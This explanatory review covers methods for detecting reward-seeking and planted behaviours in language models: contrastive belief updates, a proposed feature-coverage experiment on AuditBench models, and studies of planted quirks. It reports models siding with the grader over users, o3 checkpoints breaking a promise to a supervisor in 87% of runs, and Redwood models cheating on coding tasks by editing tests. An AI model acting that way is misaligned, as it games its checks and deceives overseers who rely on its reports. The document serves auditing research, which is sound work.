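Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions,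 the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions) − logit R(users prefer comprehensions)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

The researchers also applied the method to honesty, using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs. When the documents described the reverse, it did so in 9%, which is a gap of about 4.2 by the formula. For an early checkpoint, the figures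 were 40% and 24%, a gap of about 0.7.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, its results suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model's weak training. Their explanation is plausible, since the original model already leaned towards the grader, but the check remains incomplete.

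They also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In one model family, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. In the other family, it was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

This method needs no access to the model's features, but it can only test for rivals that researchers already suspect. The researchers could compare the grader with users because they already suspected that models might serve the grader. A gap near zero is also ambiguous, since the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Feature coverage might still help find rivals that nobody has suspected.

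### An experiment on feature coverage

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether test suites with higher feature coverage expose more planted behaviours. Most of the materials needed for one exist, since AuditBench's models are public and so are feature dictionaries for the Llama model they are built on.

Researchers could start with a pool of 10,000 prompts, run them all on every model, and record which answers show the planted behaviour. They should do the same with the original Llama, which shows some of these behaviours without any special training. A separate group who don't know the 14 behaviours would choose which features to count, at which tokens and above what threshold. They would have to fix these choices and calculate coverage before seeing any results. Otherwise, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, they could easily find a list for which coverage seems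 to predict detection.

Each of four methods would then choose suites of 100 prompts from the pool.

| Method | How it chooses prompts |
|---|---|
| Feature coverage | Repeatedly adds the prompt that activates the most new features |
| Random choice | Draws prompts at random |
| Text-embedding diversity | Picks prompts whose embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) are far apart |
| Hand-made categories | Draws equally from a list of subjects and situations that a person has written |

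The main result would be the share of planted behaviours that each method's suites expose at least once. The suites should have about the same total length, because longer prompts activate more features and may give the planted behaviours more chances to appear. Researchers should record separately whether each planted behaviour occurred and whether ordinary scoring would have caught it, since activating a mechanism doesn't guarantee a visible failure.

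Feature coverage should be compared with a stronger baseline as well as with random choice. *Test Set Diameter* (2015) chose varied inputs for a program with planted faults, without looking at how the program ran. It reached 95% of the achievable fault detection with suites 45% smaller than random choice needed. That result comes from a single program, but choosing varied inputs by their text embeddings could offer a similar advantage for language models. If feature coverage beat random choice but not embeddings, a tester would have little reason to use a feature dictionary.

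Li and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders have an advantage over clusters of hidden states because the autoencoders measure feature coverage exactly, while clusters only approximate it. That difference is true by definition, and it doesn't show that feature coverage is better at finding faults.

The size of the suites also needs to be chosen carefully, because the earlier calculation for rare features applies to rare behaviours too. The table uses random suites of 100 prompts drawn from a pool of 10,000.

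| Prompts in the pool that expose the behaviour | Chance that a random suite exposes it |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 5% |
| 50 | about 40% |
| 500 | over 99% |

If 500 randomly chosen prompts almost always expose a behaviour, the experiment can't show any advantage from choosing prompts by coverage. Constant flattery would probably be such a behaviour. Rare behaviours that some prompts in the pool still trigger would be the most informative, and the researchers could use several suite sizes to suit different behaviours.

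The 56 models provide less evidence than 56 independent tests would, because they share 14 behaviours. Averaging the results for the four versions of each behaviour first would be safer, much as DeepCrime averages over kinds of fault. Feature coverage would then have to beat a baseline on at least 12 of the 14 behaviours to pass a two-sided sign test at the 5% level. A convincing study might therefore need more behaviours than AuditBench has.

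To find out why coverage succeeded or failed, the researchers could adapt a measure that Chen and colleagues call probabilistic coupling. For each feature, they would take the prompts that activate it and calculate the share on which the planted behaviour appears. Some unrelated features would score 100% by chance. If the behaviour appears on 2% of prompts, about 20 out of 1,000 unrelated features that are each active on a single prompt would do so. The researchers would therefore need to check any high-scoring feature on new prompts.

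### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Even clear success on planted behaviours might not carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make their models unusually easy to investigate. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on conversations that showed it. Averaged over all tools, the audit success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

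Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models with seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could find a quirk still varied greatly with the training method.

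Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed the examples into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally. They were also hard to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers, where a tool that describes activations in words led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models.

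Feature dictionaries did poorly in the same study. The researchers ran prompts unrelated to the quirks and looked for features with relevant labels that had become more active after training. Only one of 12 models scored above the level expected from noise, and by a small margin (0.062 against 0.057). The noise estimate was rough, and unrelated prompts are a hard test because the quirk has no reason to appear. A coverage experiment would include prompts that trigger the behaviour, so it might give better results. It should still use models trained in several ways, because success with one training method may not generalise.

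The experiment could also include behaviours that models learned without demonstrations. Redwood's models learned to edit test files because their training rewarded any solution that passed. The o3 checkpoints are even closer to ordinary development because they come from a real training run, during which the model increasingly sided with the grader. But researchers can only include natural behaviours that somebody has already noticed, so they would probably miss the ones that are hardest to find.
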